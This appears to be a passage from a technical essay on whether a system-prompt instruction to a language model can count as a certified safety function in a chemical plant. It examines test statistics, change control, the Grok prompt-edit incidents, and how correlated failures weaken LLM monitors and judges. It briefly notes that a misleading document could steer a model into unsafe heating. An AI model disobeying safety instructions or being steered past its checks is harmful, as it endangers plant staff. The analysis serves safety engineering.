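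The names and numbers in the mathematics problems came from a fixed list, whereas operators can type anything. Importance sampling gives a correct estimate only if the sample can include every kind of request that causes failures. The method would not have found the trouble with 2/7 if that fraction had been missing from the list.

Two other recent methods are further from what the plant needs. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated the probability of very long or repetitive answers with as few as 200 queries, and their method works on hosted models. But it generates its prompts from random points in another model's vocabulary, and they stress that the results don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in use. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes an efficient way to estimate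 how often a given prompt leads to a harmful output, but it requires building an unsafe version of the model, which a customer of a hosted model usually can't do.

### Combining tests with other evidence

A test result supports a stronger claim of reliability if there were already good reasons to expect the system to be reliable. Bayesian methods express those reasons as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of the PFD before testing. Engineers can rarely justify a complete distribution, so in conservative Bayesian inference they state only what they can defend, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior consistent with it.

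Suppose engineers can defend only one statement, that with probability θ the PFD is at most ε. They want to show that it is below b. In the least favourable case, the PFD is exactly ε with probability θ, and otherwise just above b. After n tests without a failure, their confidence is:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

For the heater instruction, b is 0.002, and ε can be set at 0.0002, ten times better than required. If the engineers start out 75% sure that the instruction is this reliable, they need about 1,000 successes to reach 95% confidence that it meets the requirement. If they start at 50%, they need about 1,600, and at 10% about 2,900. If they can defend no prior confidence, the confidence they can justify stays at zero however many tests succeed. For conventional safety software, much of the initial confidence comes from a careful development process.

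This version assumes that tests are independent. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) conclude that this assumption can make assessments "extremely optimistic". A later extension, *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025), keeps the assumption but gives a more practical result, the lowest defensible probability that the software will handle the next m demands without failing. The calculation can also include failures that occurred during testing. Salako and Muhammad caution that a prior which is pessimistic for one claim may not be pessimistic for another, so engineers have to repeat the calculation for each claim.

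*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents HIP-LLM, a Bayesian method specific to language models. The method divides a model's work into domains, such as coding, and subdomains, such as coding in Python. Results in one subdomain also shift the estimates for others in the same domain, and the operational profile sets the weight of each. The method uses a range of priors instead of a single one, so its result is also a range.

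For the heater instruction, the subdomains might be direct requests, vague requests and requests to finish a late batch. Tests of the common types would then give the engineers some evidence about a rare one. Relying on that evidence is reasonable if the types are similar, but it could hide a fault that affects only one of them.

The weights matter because a model's performance can vary with the type of request, as in the earlier example of vague requests. Zhao reports that in the HIP-LLM experiments GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. If engineers do not know the mix of requests in their plant, they can calculate the PFD for every plausible mix and use the highest.

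HIP-LLM assumes that each task begins in a new session with no memory of earlier ones. That assumption suits an assistant that handles one typed command at a time, but not an agent that runs a batch overnight. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say that such work needs a different model. Engineers could treat a whole batch as one test, but each test would then take much longer and would have to reproduce everything that could happen overnight.

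### When something changes

All this evidence applies to the configuration the engineers tested. For a language model service, Zhao says that configuration includes the model's weights, system prompt, randomness settings, document retrieval, filters, caching and request routing. A new tool or a different group of operators can also change which demands arise.

Fixing a prompt can invalidate earlier test results. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempted fix may introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much worse it could make the software. If the heater instruction fails on test 900 and an engineer rewrites it, the 899 earlier successes came from a different prompt. Repeating the same tests is not enough, because the engineer wrote the new prompt to pass them.

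Repeated attempts also weaken the 95% confidence. Suppose engineers try 20 versions of the prompt, each with a true PFD of 0.002, and test each on 1,497 fresh requests. Each version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Reporting only the version that passed would overstate the evidence. They can avoid this by using one set of tests while rewriting the prompt, then running a separate acceptance test once, on the final version.

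The provider of a hosted model may make changes without telling the plant. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour typically varied more over the weeks that one model was in service than between one model and the next. Possible causes included updates to system prompts and other adjustments. A plant could remove the largest source of change by buying access to a fixed version of a model, but the provider might still alter the filters or the routing.

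### Could a hosted model be "proven in use"?

IEC 61508 allows makers to rely on a record of past operation in some cases, and calls an element with a good enough record "proven in use". The 2010 edition sets several conditions:

- The element has a clearly restricted and specified function.
- The record concerns one specific configuration of it.
- The earlier conditions of use were the same as the new ones, or close enough.
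- Users detected and reported failures reliably.
- The record is long enough to support the claimed failure rate.

According to the description of part 7 in IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), the third edition will revise the annex on the statistics of such claims, with new wording, explanations and examples.

Conversations with a popular model do not meet these conditions, however numerous they are. A general-purpose model has no restricted function, and almost none of those conversations involve a heated tank. The element that needs a record is the combination of model, system prompt and tools that controls the heater.

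A manufacturer could sell that combination to many plants and collect their records. Showing with 95% confidence that it meets the busy plant's limit of one failure in 1,000 years takes about 3,000 years of operation without a failure, which 300 identical plants could accumulate in ten years. Models do not stay current for that long. The four deployments that Williams and colleagues studied all fell between August 2025 and March 2026. If a version stayed in service for one year, the manufacturer would need 3,000 plants and would not have the full record until the version was withdrawn.

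Reporting would be difficult too. Plant staff would notice a burst tank, but the relief valve would prevent most bursts, and a heater that came on briefly in a hot tank might leave only a line in a log. The manufacturer would also need to know how many demands there had been. It could find out by sending each request to a second copy of the assistant that had no heater instruction and no connection to the tank, and counting how often that copy tried to switch the heater on.

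An open-weight model on the plant's own computers would meet the configuration condition much more easily, since nobody outside could change or withdraw it. The manufacturer could keep the same version for ten years, though it would fall far behind newer models. Building the record would still take hundreds of similar plants, and they would all have to run the assistant before the record existed, while some other safeguard kept their tanks safe.

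## Could a prompt be specified, verified and changed like safety software?

Even if the heater instruction passed all 1,497 tests, it would not qualify as safety software under IEC 61508, because the standard also sets requirements for how software is developed. Ladkin (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, explains that, by design, the standard assigns no probability to systematic failures. It instead uses systematic capability, a rating from 1 to 4 of how well an element's development guards against such failures. The heater instruction has to meet SIL 2, so on its own it would need a rating of at least 2.

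### Why developers have to show their methods

Developers earn the rating by using prescribed techniques, which IEC (2010) describes as "graded against the required systematic capability". A template from CASS (2023), a scheme for assessing conformity with the standard, shows how the requirements increase. At SIL 2, tests of each software module must run every statement. At SIL 3 they must also take every branch, and at SIL 4 developers must specify the safety function in a formal, mathematical notation.

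According to Bishop's *SILs and Software* (2005), HSE introduced safety integrity levels because people thought that design faults could not be treated as a matter of probability. IEC 61508 later attached failure rates to the levels, which implied that the techniques prescribed for a level would achieve its rate. Bishop objects that this link has no technical basis. In one project that followed a SIL 1 process, developers wrote 200,000 lines of code and found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous. Bishop's method predicted a dangerous failure every 1,440 to 2,880 hours, while SIL 1 requires at least 100,000 hours between them. The equipment then ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, so the prediction was probably pessimistic, but 3,000 hours is far too short to show that the equipment met SIL 1.

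Ladkin is also sceptical, calling the method "check-boxy" because it records whether developers used a technique but not how or why. Given these criticisms, a prompt should not fail merely because its developers skipped some techniques, as long as engineers have another way to find the faults those techniques would have caught. Testing alone is not enough, because it misses faults that appear only in untested conditions, which reading a program can reveal.

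Clause 9.2 of ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted, lists five problems in verifying machine-learning models. They are the lack of a prior specification, inseparable behaviours, limited test coverage, unpredictability and drift. All five come up when engineers try to develop the heater instruction as safety software.

### What is the specification?

CASS assessors check that safety requirements are precise, unambiguous and complete for every mode of operation. The plant can write such a requirement for the heater: during start-up, normal running and maintenance, the heater must be off whenever the liquid is above 80 °C or there is no valid temperature reading. Many uses of machine learning are harder to specify. The technical report gives the example of a system that has to detect all pedestrians, where engineers struggle to define in advance every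 case, such as a person in a wheelchair.

In conventional software, a programmer writes code to meet each requirement, and a reviewer can trace the requirement to particular lines. The technical report points out that in machine learning the choice of training data replaces the specification, so there are no individual statements to trace a particular behaviour to. A system prompt only partly fills this gap. *AI Assurance* (2026), a paper on testing business software, calls a prompt a "behavioural specification", and an engineer can trace the fire hazard to the sentence about 80 °C. The engineer cannot trace it any further, because the supplier trained the model before the plant wrote the sentence, and nobody can point to the part of the model that carries it out.

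A prompt can also leave requirements out without anyone noticing. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models met 41.1% of the requirements that the prompt did not mention. But prompts with missing requirements were twice as likely to perform worse after a change of model or wording, and accuracy sometimes fell by more than 20%. The heater line, for example, does not cover a missing thermometer reading, so a model might refuse in that case today and comply after its next update.

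Yang and colleagues found that writing every requirement into the prompt did not consistently help, because requirements can conflict and models can follow only a limited number at once.

### What is the design?

Under CASS, the design notation should be unambiguously defined, or restricted to features that are. A PLC language meets this condition because its rules define exactly what "temperature > 80" means. English has no such rules, so the effect of the sentence about the heater depends on the model that processes it.

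The model therefore has a role similar to a compiler's, which is to translate source code into machine instructions. Under the CASS template, even a change in how a compiler optimises code counts as a significant modification of the software and goes through the full procedure. By the same reasoning, a new version of the model would be a significant modification of the heater function even if the prompt hadn't changed.

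Another design requirement is that the safety-related part should be simple and separate from the rest of the system. Engineers normally design measures against different risks so that they don't interfere with each other and can be tested separately. According to the technical report, this fails for trained models because data added to reduce one risk also affects the measures against others.

Lines in a prompt can interfere in the same way. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to its coding tool that made the model less wordy by, among other things, limiting it to 25 words between tool calls. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. After the release, the company ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines one at a time to see what each did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models,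 and Anthropic concluded that the instruction, combined with other prompt changes, had made the model worse at coding.

A request for shorter answers has no obvious connection to the quality of code. In the plant, a similar request might change how often the model obeys the heater instruction, so engineers would have to test the prompt as a whole. Under the CASS template, if software mixes safety functions with others, all of it counts as safety-related unless its designers can show that the other functions cannot interfere with the safety functions. For the assistant, that would include every line of the prompt and the model itself.

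### What can engineers review and test?

Reviewers can read the heater line and would probably notice a value of 180 °C. They can also inspect the software that inserts the temperature and the tool that sends commands to the PLC, but they cannot check the model's response to the line in the same way.

This also affects testing. According to the technical report, testers of conventional software can use both the structure of the problem and the structure of the program, which partly correspond. The interlock has one comparison and two outcomes. If it behaves correctly at 79 °C, 80 °C and 81 °C, an engineer who has read the code has good reason to expect the right result at 95 °C. A language model's success at 81 °C is much weaker evidence that it will succeed at 95 °C, or at 81 °C with a differently worded request.

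Unpredictability adds to the difficulty. The technical report notes that AI outputs can appear random even though the algorithm is deterministic. Switching off the randomness in the model's choice of words would make a test repeatable, but an engineer still could not predict from the prompt how the model would answer an untested request.

Annex A of the technical report assesses which techniques in the software part of IEC 61508 carry over to AI. It formally covers only AI technology that can already comply with existing safety standards, so its favourable assessments are a best case when applied to a language model.

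| Technique | Assessment in the technical report | For the heater instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box and probabilistic testing | Applicable | Engineers can send requests and log the resulting commands |
| Configuration management and regression tests | Applicable | Works for the prompt, but a hosted model may change unannounced |
| Impact analysis | Applicable, with foreseeable changes planned in advance | Engineers cannot confine the effects of a change to one function |
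| Suitable programming language, coding standards | Very difficult for the model | English has no fixed technical meaning |
| Static analysis, which examines code without running it | Can be more difficult for the model | Works for the surrounding software |
| Running every statement and branch | Possible for the model's code, but less informative | Shows almost nothing about obedience |
| Formal proof | Hardly possible for a whole AI application | Possible for a small program that checks commands |

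The techniques that carry over to prompts mostly treat the model as a black box or control the documentation around it, while techniques that depend on understanding the program work badly. For example, a neural network performs largely the same calculations for every input, so a single request about a pump speed could run nearly all of the model's code. That test would satisfy the wording of the SIL 2 requirement to run every statement, but it would provide no evidence about the heater.

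Size also matters. Bishop cites three faults per thousand lines as achievable with good commercial practice. At that rate, a ten-line interlock would contain 0.03 faults on average, and a reviewer could read all ten lines in a few minutes. Nobody can count the faults in billions of learned parameters this way.

### How a model learns and what it learns

Khlaaf, who objects to failure rates for software, also doubts that a prescribed development process can assure a learned model. In such a process, which safety engineers call "production excellence", developers apply increasingly rigorous techniques to reach a higher SIL. Khlaaf argues that this assumes a system's design and construction determine what it does. A machine-learning model's design "determines only how it learns", and its behaviour comes from the data. A developer could document every step and review every line of the training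 code and still not know whether the model will refuse to heat a hot tank.

Khlaaf does not dismiss software standards, because ordinary bugs in the code around a model can also be dangerous. In one example Khlaaf cites, an invalid number caused uncontrolled acceleration. Khlaaf proposes extending formal methods from the system's design to the origin and handling of its data. A plant that buys access to a hosted model would need the supplier's cooperation to do this.

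The model's tendency to comply with a prompt comes from training that nobody at the plant designed or saw. The sentence about 80 °C tells the model exactly what to do about the heater, but it does not supply what the training process lacks.

Khlaaf wrote this in March 2023, and models have become much better at following instructions since. That lowers the failure rate but doesn't answer the argument, because the rate still can't be known from the development process, only from tests. Someone who also accepts Khlaaf's objection to failure rates has no way to give the instruction a SIL. Zhao's defence of such rates makes test results useful again but doesn't supply the missing development evidence.

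### Do system prompts produce stable behaviour?

If research had shown that models respond to system prompts in a stable way, the text of a prompt could replace some of that evidence. In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) looked for such research. They searched the literature from 2022 to 2025, narrowed 923 records to 287 papers, and extracted each paper's claims about what system-level instructions could or could not achieve.

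Some papers reported that stating values explicitly made unsafe outputs less frequent, and that deployers could adjust a model's limits without retraining it. But others found models that remained unsafe for particular uses despite explicit safety instructions. Several found that models followed built-in values such as helpfulness more reliably than values defined by users. The last finding matters for the tank because the 80 °C limit is the plant's own rule and an operator is asking for help.

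Neumann and colleagues conclude that technical evidence does not consistently support the assumption that prompts give stable control, and they warn of a "false sense of control". Their review compares claims rather than combining measured effects, and the papers it covers predate the strongest current models. It therefore shows only that deployers cannot assume stability in general. A particular prompt could still be stable with a particular model, but someone would have to demonstrate it.

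Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) develop the point in a later article about proposals for a US regulator of advanced AI, *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions*. They argue that a prompt shows what its developer intends, not what the model will do, and that a regulator that approved models based on their prompts would risk the "certification of intent rather than performance". Some of their reasons concern vague terms such as "truth-seeking", which people interpret differently. Those reasons apply less to the heater line, which contains a number and names a device. But even perfectly clear text is not evidence that the model will obey it, so an assessor who read the line and approved it would have checked only what the plant intended.

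### When one word changes

The CASS template requires a written request before anyone modifies safety software. The request must state the reason for the change, its scope and the hazards it may affect. An impact analysis then identifies which parts of the software will change and which development stages the engineers must repeat.

Suppose an engineer lowers the interlock's limit from 80 °C to 75 °C. A search of the PLC program would list every line that uses the limit, and the engineer could check each one. Now suppose someone softens "never switch the heater on" to "avoid switching the heater on" in the prompt. The change might make the model more likely to heat a hot tank. *Prompt Governance?* cites evidence that even the choice between "must" and "should" can affect a model's response. The change might also affect how the model follows other prohibitions, and nothing in the prompt limits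 how far the effect could spread.

The conclusion of that impact analysis is that the change could affect everything the assistant does. This is a legitimate result, and the remedy is to validate the whole system again. The heater instruction alone would need about four hours of automated tests. The assistant's other safety-related instructions would need their own tests, and any failure would mean rewording and starting the process again.

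The template also requires the plant to name the people who make, approve and validate each change, and to establish their competence. A process engineer can judge whether 80 °C is the right limit, but judging whether a model will respond better to "never" or "must not" is a different skill, which much of the research in *Prompt Governance?* describes as trial and error. An expert's approval of a new prompt therefore gives less assurance than the same expert's approval of a new PLC program.

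### When the supplier changes the model

An impact analysis can't begin if nobody knows something has changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that users of ordinary software libraries receive numbered versions, which they can test before adopting. Providers of hosted language models may update the weights, safety policies or servers while customers keep using the same address and version name.

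The technical report's fifth problem, drift, mainly concerns changes in the world that make a model's training data out of date. In the plant, operators might start calling a batch by a new name. A hosted model can also drift when its provider updates it. The technical report recommends deciding in advance how to handle foreseeable changes, for example in a "model change protocol". The plant's protocol might block the assistant's access to the heater until the new version has passed the tests. That works for updates the provider announces.

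The owner often cannot keep the old version of a model. CASS expects the owner to keep master copies of safety software for as long as it is in use, and to be able to rebuild earlier versions. According to *AI Assurance*, providers retire hosted versions within 12 to 18 months of release, while a chemical plant may run for decades. Each replacement would require revalidating every prompt the assistant uses, including any separate prompts for interpreting requests or checking replies. An open-weight model on the plant's own computers would avoid this problem.

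### The unauthorised change to Grok

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot on X, to direct it to give a specific answer on a political topic. Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations, including one about business software, as VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reports. Reuters' *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments* (2025) reports that the change had bypassed the normal review.

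xAI had a review process, but one person could evidently get around it. The CASS template is stricter and requires the configuration management system to prevent unauthorised changes. In the plant, the software could refuse to load a prompt without two engineers' approval. An employee with enough access can also alter a program, but the Grok incident shows how much damage a small edit can do when a prompt serves every user at once. If a manufacturer supplied the same assistant to 300 plants, one unreviewed edit could remove the line about the heater from the prompt in all of them.

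xAI promised to publish its prompts, add further checks and set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock. Less than two months later, on 7 July, an update to other code brought old, withdrawn instructions back into Grok's input. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update was live for 16 hours. To find the lines responsible, xAI had to experiment with removing parts of the instructions, according to its statement, which the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced. One of the lines told Grok to reply "just like a human" and keep the post engaging.

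Reviewing edits to the prompt might not have prevented the July failure, because a code update introduced the instructions. Change control for the heater line would have to cover all the software that assembles the model's input, including any program that shortens old conversations.

### What prompts make easier

Prompts have advantages for change control. Anyone at the plant can read the heater line, but few operators can read a PLC program. Engineers can store each version with its author, date and reason, and restore an earlier one within minutes. Neumann and colleagues agree that such records are useful, and want them to include test results and the names of each change's approvers.

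Ordinary code does not always do better than a prompt. Anthropic's report on its coding tool also describes a programming bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning. The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, and it affected users for 15 days, while the prompt line about shorter answers was in use for four. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes the tool's system prompt, and it releases riskier changes gradually.

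Other developers recommend similar routines. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed set of tests, covering important cases and past failures, that runs automatically whenever the model, the prompt or the underlying documents change. Developers compare the results with earlier ones to find problems such as weaker refusals, then accept or reverse the change. *PRISM* (2026) describes a system that repeats its tests every day, so it detects a change in a hosted model within 24 hours. The system then drafts a corrected prompt for a person to approve.

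A day's delay may be acceptable for customer service, but the busy plant receives 200 dangerous requests a year, an average of 0.55 a day. If an unannounced update made the model ignore the heater line completely, an average of 0.55 dangerous failures could occur before the next daily test. The tolerable rate is only 0.001 a year, so one such day would use up the allowance for about 550 years.

Testing an update before it goes live avoids this delay, but only if the plant controls the update. There also have to be enough tests. If an update raised the model's failure rate on dangerous requests to 1%, five times the quiet plant's limit, the model would still have a 37% chance of passing all 100 cases in a set of 100 independent ones.

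## Can a safeguard count if it sits inside the model it restrains?

Even if the heater instruction had passed all its tests and its developers had met every process requirement, IEC 61508 would still limit the SIL that the plant could claim, because the level also depends on how a safeguard is built. Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Extension to Chapter 2. Architectural Constraints* that these limits stop engineers from using overly optimistic failure figures to justify designs that are too simple. A safety function's SIL is the lowest level it reaches on any requirement. If its calculated PFD is in the SIL 3 range but its architecture allows only SIL 2, it counts as SIL 2.

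### Fault tolerance and safe failures

The constraints depend on two properties. The first is hardware fault tolerance, the number of dangerous faults a part of a safety function can have and still work. It is 0 with a single thermometer and 1 with two thermometers if either can cut the heater's power.

The safe failure fraction is the share of a device's failures that are either harmless or detected in time:

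SFF = (safe + dangerous detected) ÷ (safe + dangerous detected + dangerous undetected)

Suppose that of every 100 thermometer failures, 40 make the reading too high, so the heater switches off unnecessarily. Another 45 make the reading too low, but a self-test detects the fault and cuts the power. The last 15 make the reading too low without anyone noticing. The safe failure fraction counts the first two groups, so it is 85%.

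The limits are stricter for complex elements, known as type B. An element is type B if its failure modes are not well defined, if engineers cannot fully determine how it behaves when faulty, or if there is too little dependable failure data. Controllers that run software usually fall into this group. For type B elements, IEC sets these maximum levels in the second part of IEC 61508:

| Safe failure fraction | Fault tolerance 0 | Fault tolerance 1 | Fault tolerance 2 |
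|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | Not allowed | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 60% to below 90% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 90% to below 99% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
| 99% or more | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 |

If the thermometer is type B, one of them is enough for SIL 1, but a SIL 2 function needs two.

This table covers hardware. The standard deals with systematic failures, such as disobedience, through its rules on development, so an assessor could not look up a prompt here. Applying the table to the heater line is only an analogy, but both properties matter for a prompt too. If the model disobeys once, nothing else inside it keeps the heater off, so the fault tolerance is 0. The disobedient command looks like any other, so without an outside check the failure is dangerous and undetected. Such an element would probably fall in the table's top left cell, "not allowed", even with a measured PFD of 0.002.

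The analogy should not go much further, because the safe failure fraction rewards needless refusals. In the controller test described earlier, Llama 3.1 8B denied 15 safe commands and allowed one unsafe command, which would give it a score of 94%. The far more useful Mistral Small made one mistake of each kind and would score 50%. Lundteigen and Rausand warn against using this relative measure to compare products. They also ask what the table's levels are based on and whether such rules give false comfort, but they conclude that the constraints help preserve good practice.

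The standard has a second route, for devices with an extensive operating record, that does not use the safe failure fraction. The certification company exida suggests a record of 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years, across at least ten applications. On this route, a SIL 2 function needs no fault tolerance in low demand mode but must tolerate one fault in high demand mode. By analogy, the quiet plant could rely on one safeguard, while the busy plant would need two.

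### Independent of what?

LOPA covers safeguards of every kind, including relief valves and human responses, so its criteria apply directly to the heater line. According to *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)* by AIChE, the American professional body for chemical engineers, a layer must be able to stop an accident "without being adversely affected by the initiating event" or by any other layer. AIChE lists seven attributes that such a layer needs. Four, as worded by the consultancy The Petro Solutions, are convenient for testing a prompt: specificity, independence, dependability and auditability.

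The heater line does fairly well on specificity because it names one device and one temperature, but it covers only one way of overheating the tank. Primatech explains that a layer must also work in every operating mode and respond in time. The model acts only when the software calls it, so the line cannot stop a heater that is already running, as in the earlier example of a request at 75 °C.

The probability of failure on demand (PFD) measures dependability, and tests could support a PFD estimate for a fixed configuration if their assumptions hold. The prompt line is only partly auditable, because an auditor can read it and check the command log but cannot inspect how the model will apply it next time.

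The heater line fails the independence requirement. Suppose the model misreads "get this batch back on schedule" as a request for heat. The same model, working from the same text, then has to recognise that heating is forbidden. The decision to heat and the check against the rule also rely on the same temperature reading. If the software supplies an old value of 40 °C for a tank that is now at 92 °C, heating looks sensible and the rule appears to permit it. Both also depend on the same context, so a document falsely stating that the tank is in test mode could lead the model to heat the tank and also lead it to conclude that the rule doesn't apply.

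The operator often causes the demand by asking for heat at the wrong moment. The model's refusal then corrects someone else's mistake, so the prompt line has some independence from the cause, unless the operator's wording also misleads the model. The line has no independence when the model itself decides to heat the tank, as an agent running a batch overnight might.

Process engineers face this problem with ordinary instruments. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) analyses a fuel tank like the one that overflowed at Buncefield, England, in 2005 and caused a huge explosion. A gauge shows the operators when to stop filling, and a high-level alarm uses the same gauge. If the gauge sticks, the tank can overflow without setting off the alarm. The analysis can credit the alarm with a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1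 at best, because the gauge does not conform to IEC 61511. A separate switch higher up the tank stops the filling automatically.

The heater line is like that alarm when the gauge has stuck. Analysts usually give an ordinary control system no credit for stopping an accident that began in that system.

### Two checks that fail together

The plant could use a second call to a language model to review each command before it reaches the PLC. Suppose the assistant's prompt and the reviewer each miss 5% of dangerous commands. If they fail independently, a fraction of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 gets past both. That is in the SIL 2 band but does not meet the heater's target of 0.002.

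But the two may share causes of failure, such as a wrong temperature or a misleading phrase. Engineers often describe this with a beta factor, β, the share of each safeguard's failures that also defeat the other. If each fails with probability p:

PFD of the pair ≈ β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

With β at 20%, the shared failures contribute 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 and the independent ones contribute (0.8 × 0.05)² = 0.0016. The total is about 0.012, which is only SIL 1.

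| Shared failures (β) | PFD of the pair | Band |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0025 | SIL 2 |
| 5% | 0.0048 | SIL 2 |
| 10% | 0.0070 | SIL 2 |
| 20% | 0.0116 | SIL 1 |
| 50% | 0.0256 | SIL 1 |
| 100% | 0.05 | SIL 1 |

The pair no longer meets SIL 2 when β exceeds about 16%. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on protection systems at the Large Hadron Collider, makes the general point that even a small common cause can dominate when the independent failure probabilities are small. In the 20% example, the common cause accounts for 86% of the total failure probability.

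Adding a third check with the same shared failures would only reduce the PFD from 0.0116 to 0.01 + 0.04³, or about 0.0101, and no number of further checks could bring it below 0.01. Halving each check's failure probability to 0.025 would help more, reducing the PFD of two checks to 0.0054.

The error from assuming independence grows with the number of layers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) illustrates the value of defence in depth, the use of several safeguards against the same failure, with a combined failure probability of 1 in 10 billion. Five independent safeguards that each fail 1% of the time would achieve that. If all five shared 20% of their failures, the combined probability would be about 1 in 500, or 20 million times higher. The paper treats independence as an assumption and examines whether AI safety techniques share failure modes.

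### How much independence does another model bring?

The cheapest second check is another copy of the same model with the same prompt. How much it adds depends on how the failures are spread over the requests. As before, let P(x) be the share of dangerous requests of kind x and F(x) the model's probability of failing on them. If the two copies draw their answers separately, the chance that both fail is:

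Σ P(x) × F(x)² = (average F)² + variance of F

In the earlier example, the model failed on 0.1% of plain requests and 5% of vague ones, and a tenth of the requests were vague, which gave a PFD of 0.0059. The probability that two copies both fail is 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.05², or 0.00025. This is about seven times the 0.000035 obtained by squaring the PFD, because both copies are more likely to fail on vague requests. If the model always answers the same input in the same way, F(x) is 0 or 1 for each exact request, and the second copy adds no protection.

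Rewording the second prompt can help if the model fails on one wording and not the other. Asking the second copy to review a command instead of carrying out a request may help more because the task is different. But both copies still have the same training and usually the same information. Engineers would have to measure the gain on the plant's own requests by counting how often both checks fail on the same request, not only how often each fails.

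Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, made that measurement for safeguards on agents, using 1,119 proposed actions, of which 560 should have been blocked. Four language models, one from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, and a conventional program each judged every action. The program used 174 rules to look for dangerous patterns in the action's text.

| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Expected if independent | Missed by both |
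|---|---|---|---|
| Two model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and a model judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The two judges together missed almost five times as many dangerous actions as independent checks would have. That corresponds to a β of about 46% in the formula above. With that value, the plant's two checks, which each miss 5% of dangerous commands, would together miss 2.4%, about half as many as one check alone.

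To compare pairs, Yang converts each result into an effective number of independent layers:

effective layers = ln(share missed by all) ÷ ln(average share missed by one)

The average is a geometric mean. For the two judges in the table, the result is ln(0.052) ÷ ln(0.105), or 1.3. Across all the pairs, two judges counted as 1.2 to 1.6 layers, while the rules paired with one judge counted as 1.8 to 2.1.

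A check's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to what it added. For each of the four possible teams of three judges, Yang counted how many actions another check would catch that the whole team had missed. Across the teams, the rules caught 86 and a fourth judge caught 22 on the stricter count, which treats sending an action to a human reviewer as a miss. If that counts as a catch, the totals are 31 and 21. An additional set of rules reduced the program's own miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that the teams had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions by itself, but it still caught nine that the teams had missed on the stricter count.

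It is less clear why the judges fail together. Some actions may be hard for any judge to recognise, or the models may share blind spots from similar training. Depending on the method, Yang attributed between 32% and 62% of the overlap to difficulty, and concluded that the data could not separate the two causes. In the plant, both causes have the same effect on the PFD but need different remedies. Clearer temperature data would help judges recognise difficult actions, whereas shared blind spots call for a different kind of check.

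Yang's experiment also found that, in 50 of 112 batches for one of the judges, the provider served an older model than the one requested. A plant that pays for two different models to keep its safeguard independent might therefore not always get them.

Other studies point the same way, though none provides a β. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company overlapped more, but so did accurate models from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them. These percentages exclude cases where only one model was wrong,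 which is when a second check helps.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Forecasting is very different from comparing a temperature with a limit, and GPT-4o is an old model. But newer models may be no more independent, since Kim and colleagues found more overlap among more accurate models.

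Shared failures can also come from the instructions. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson, who had found that separately written programs often fail on the same inputs. The study had coding agents write 48 programs from one specification and ran them on a million random inputs. A single program failed 387 times on average, and groups of three that decided by majority vote failed 131 times. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have averaged less than one failure. The study traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

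Voting still removed two thirds of the failures, so a second model can be well worth having. But if the heater rule is unclear, for instance about which of two temperatures it refers to, every model that reads it may make the same mistake.

### Supervision by conventional logic

Safety engineers have a more direct solution, which is to put the safeguard outside the model and build it from something else. The technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted, ISO/IEC TR 5469, prefers an architecture that can tolerate a failure to one that relies only on improving the AI. Its clause 10.2 describes three such architectures, which designers can use separately or together:

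- A monitor detects unsafe behaviour and switches to a simpler back-up without AI. The back-up can be another controller or just a power cut.
- A supervisor restricts the AI to a set of safe actions. Engineers sometimes call this a safety cage.
- Several AI components work on the same task, and a voter combines their outputs.

The technical report allows the monitor to use AI too, but the monitor's designers must then justify how independent it is of the system it monitors. For components that vote, the report recommends diversity in areas such as development teams, training data, sensors and the AI technology itself. Two prompts for the same hosted model would share almost all of these.

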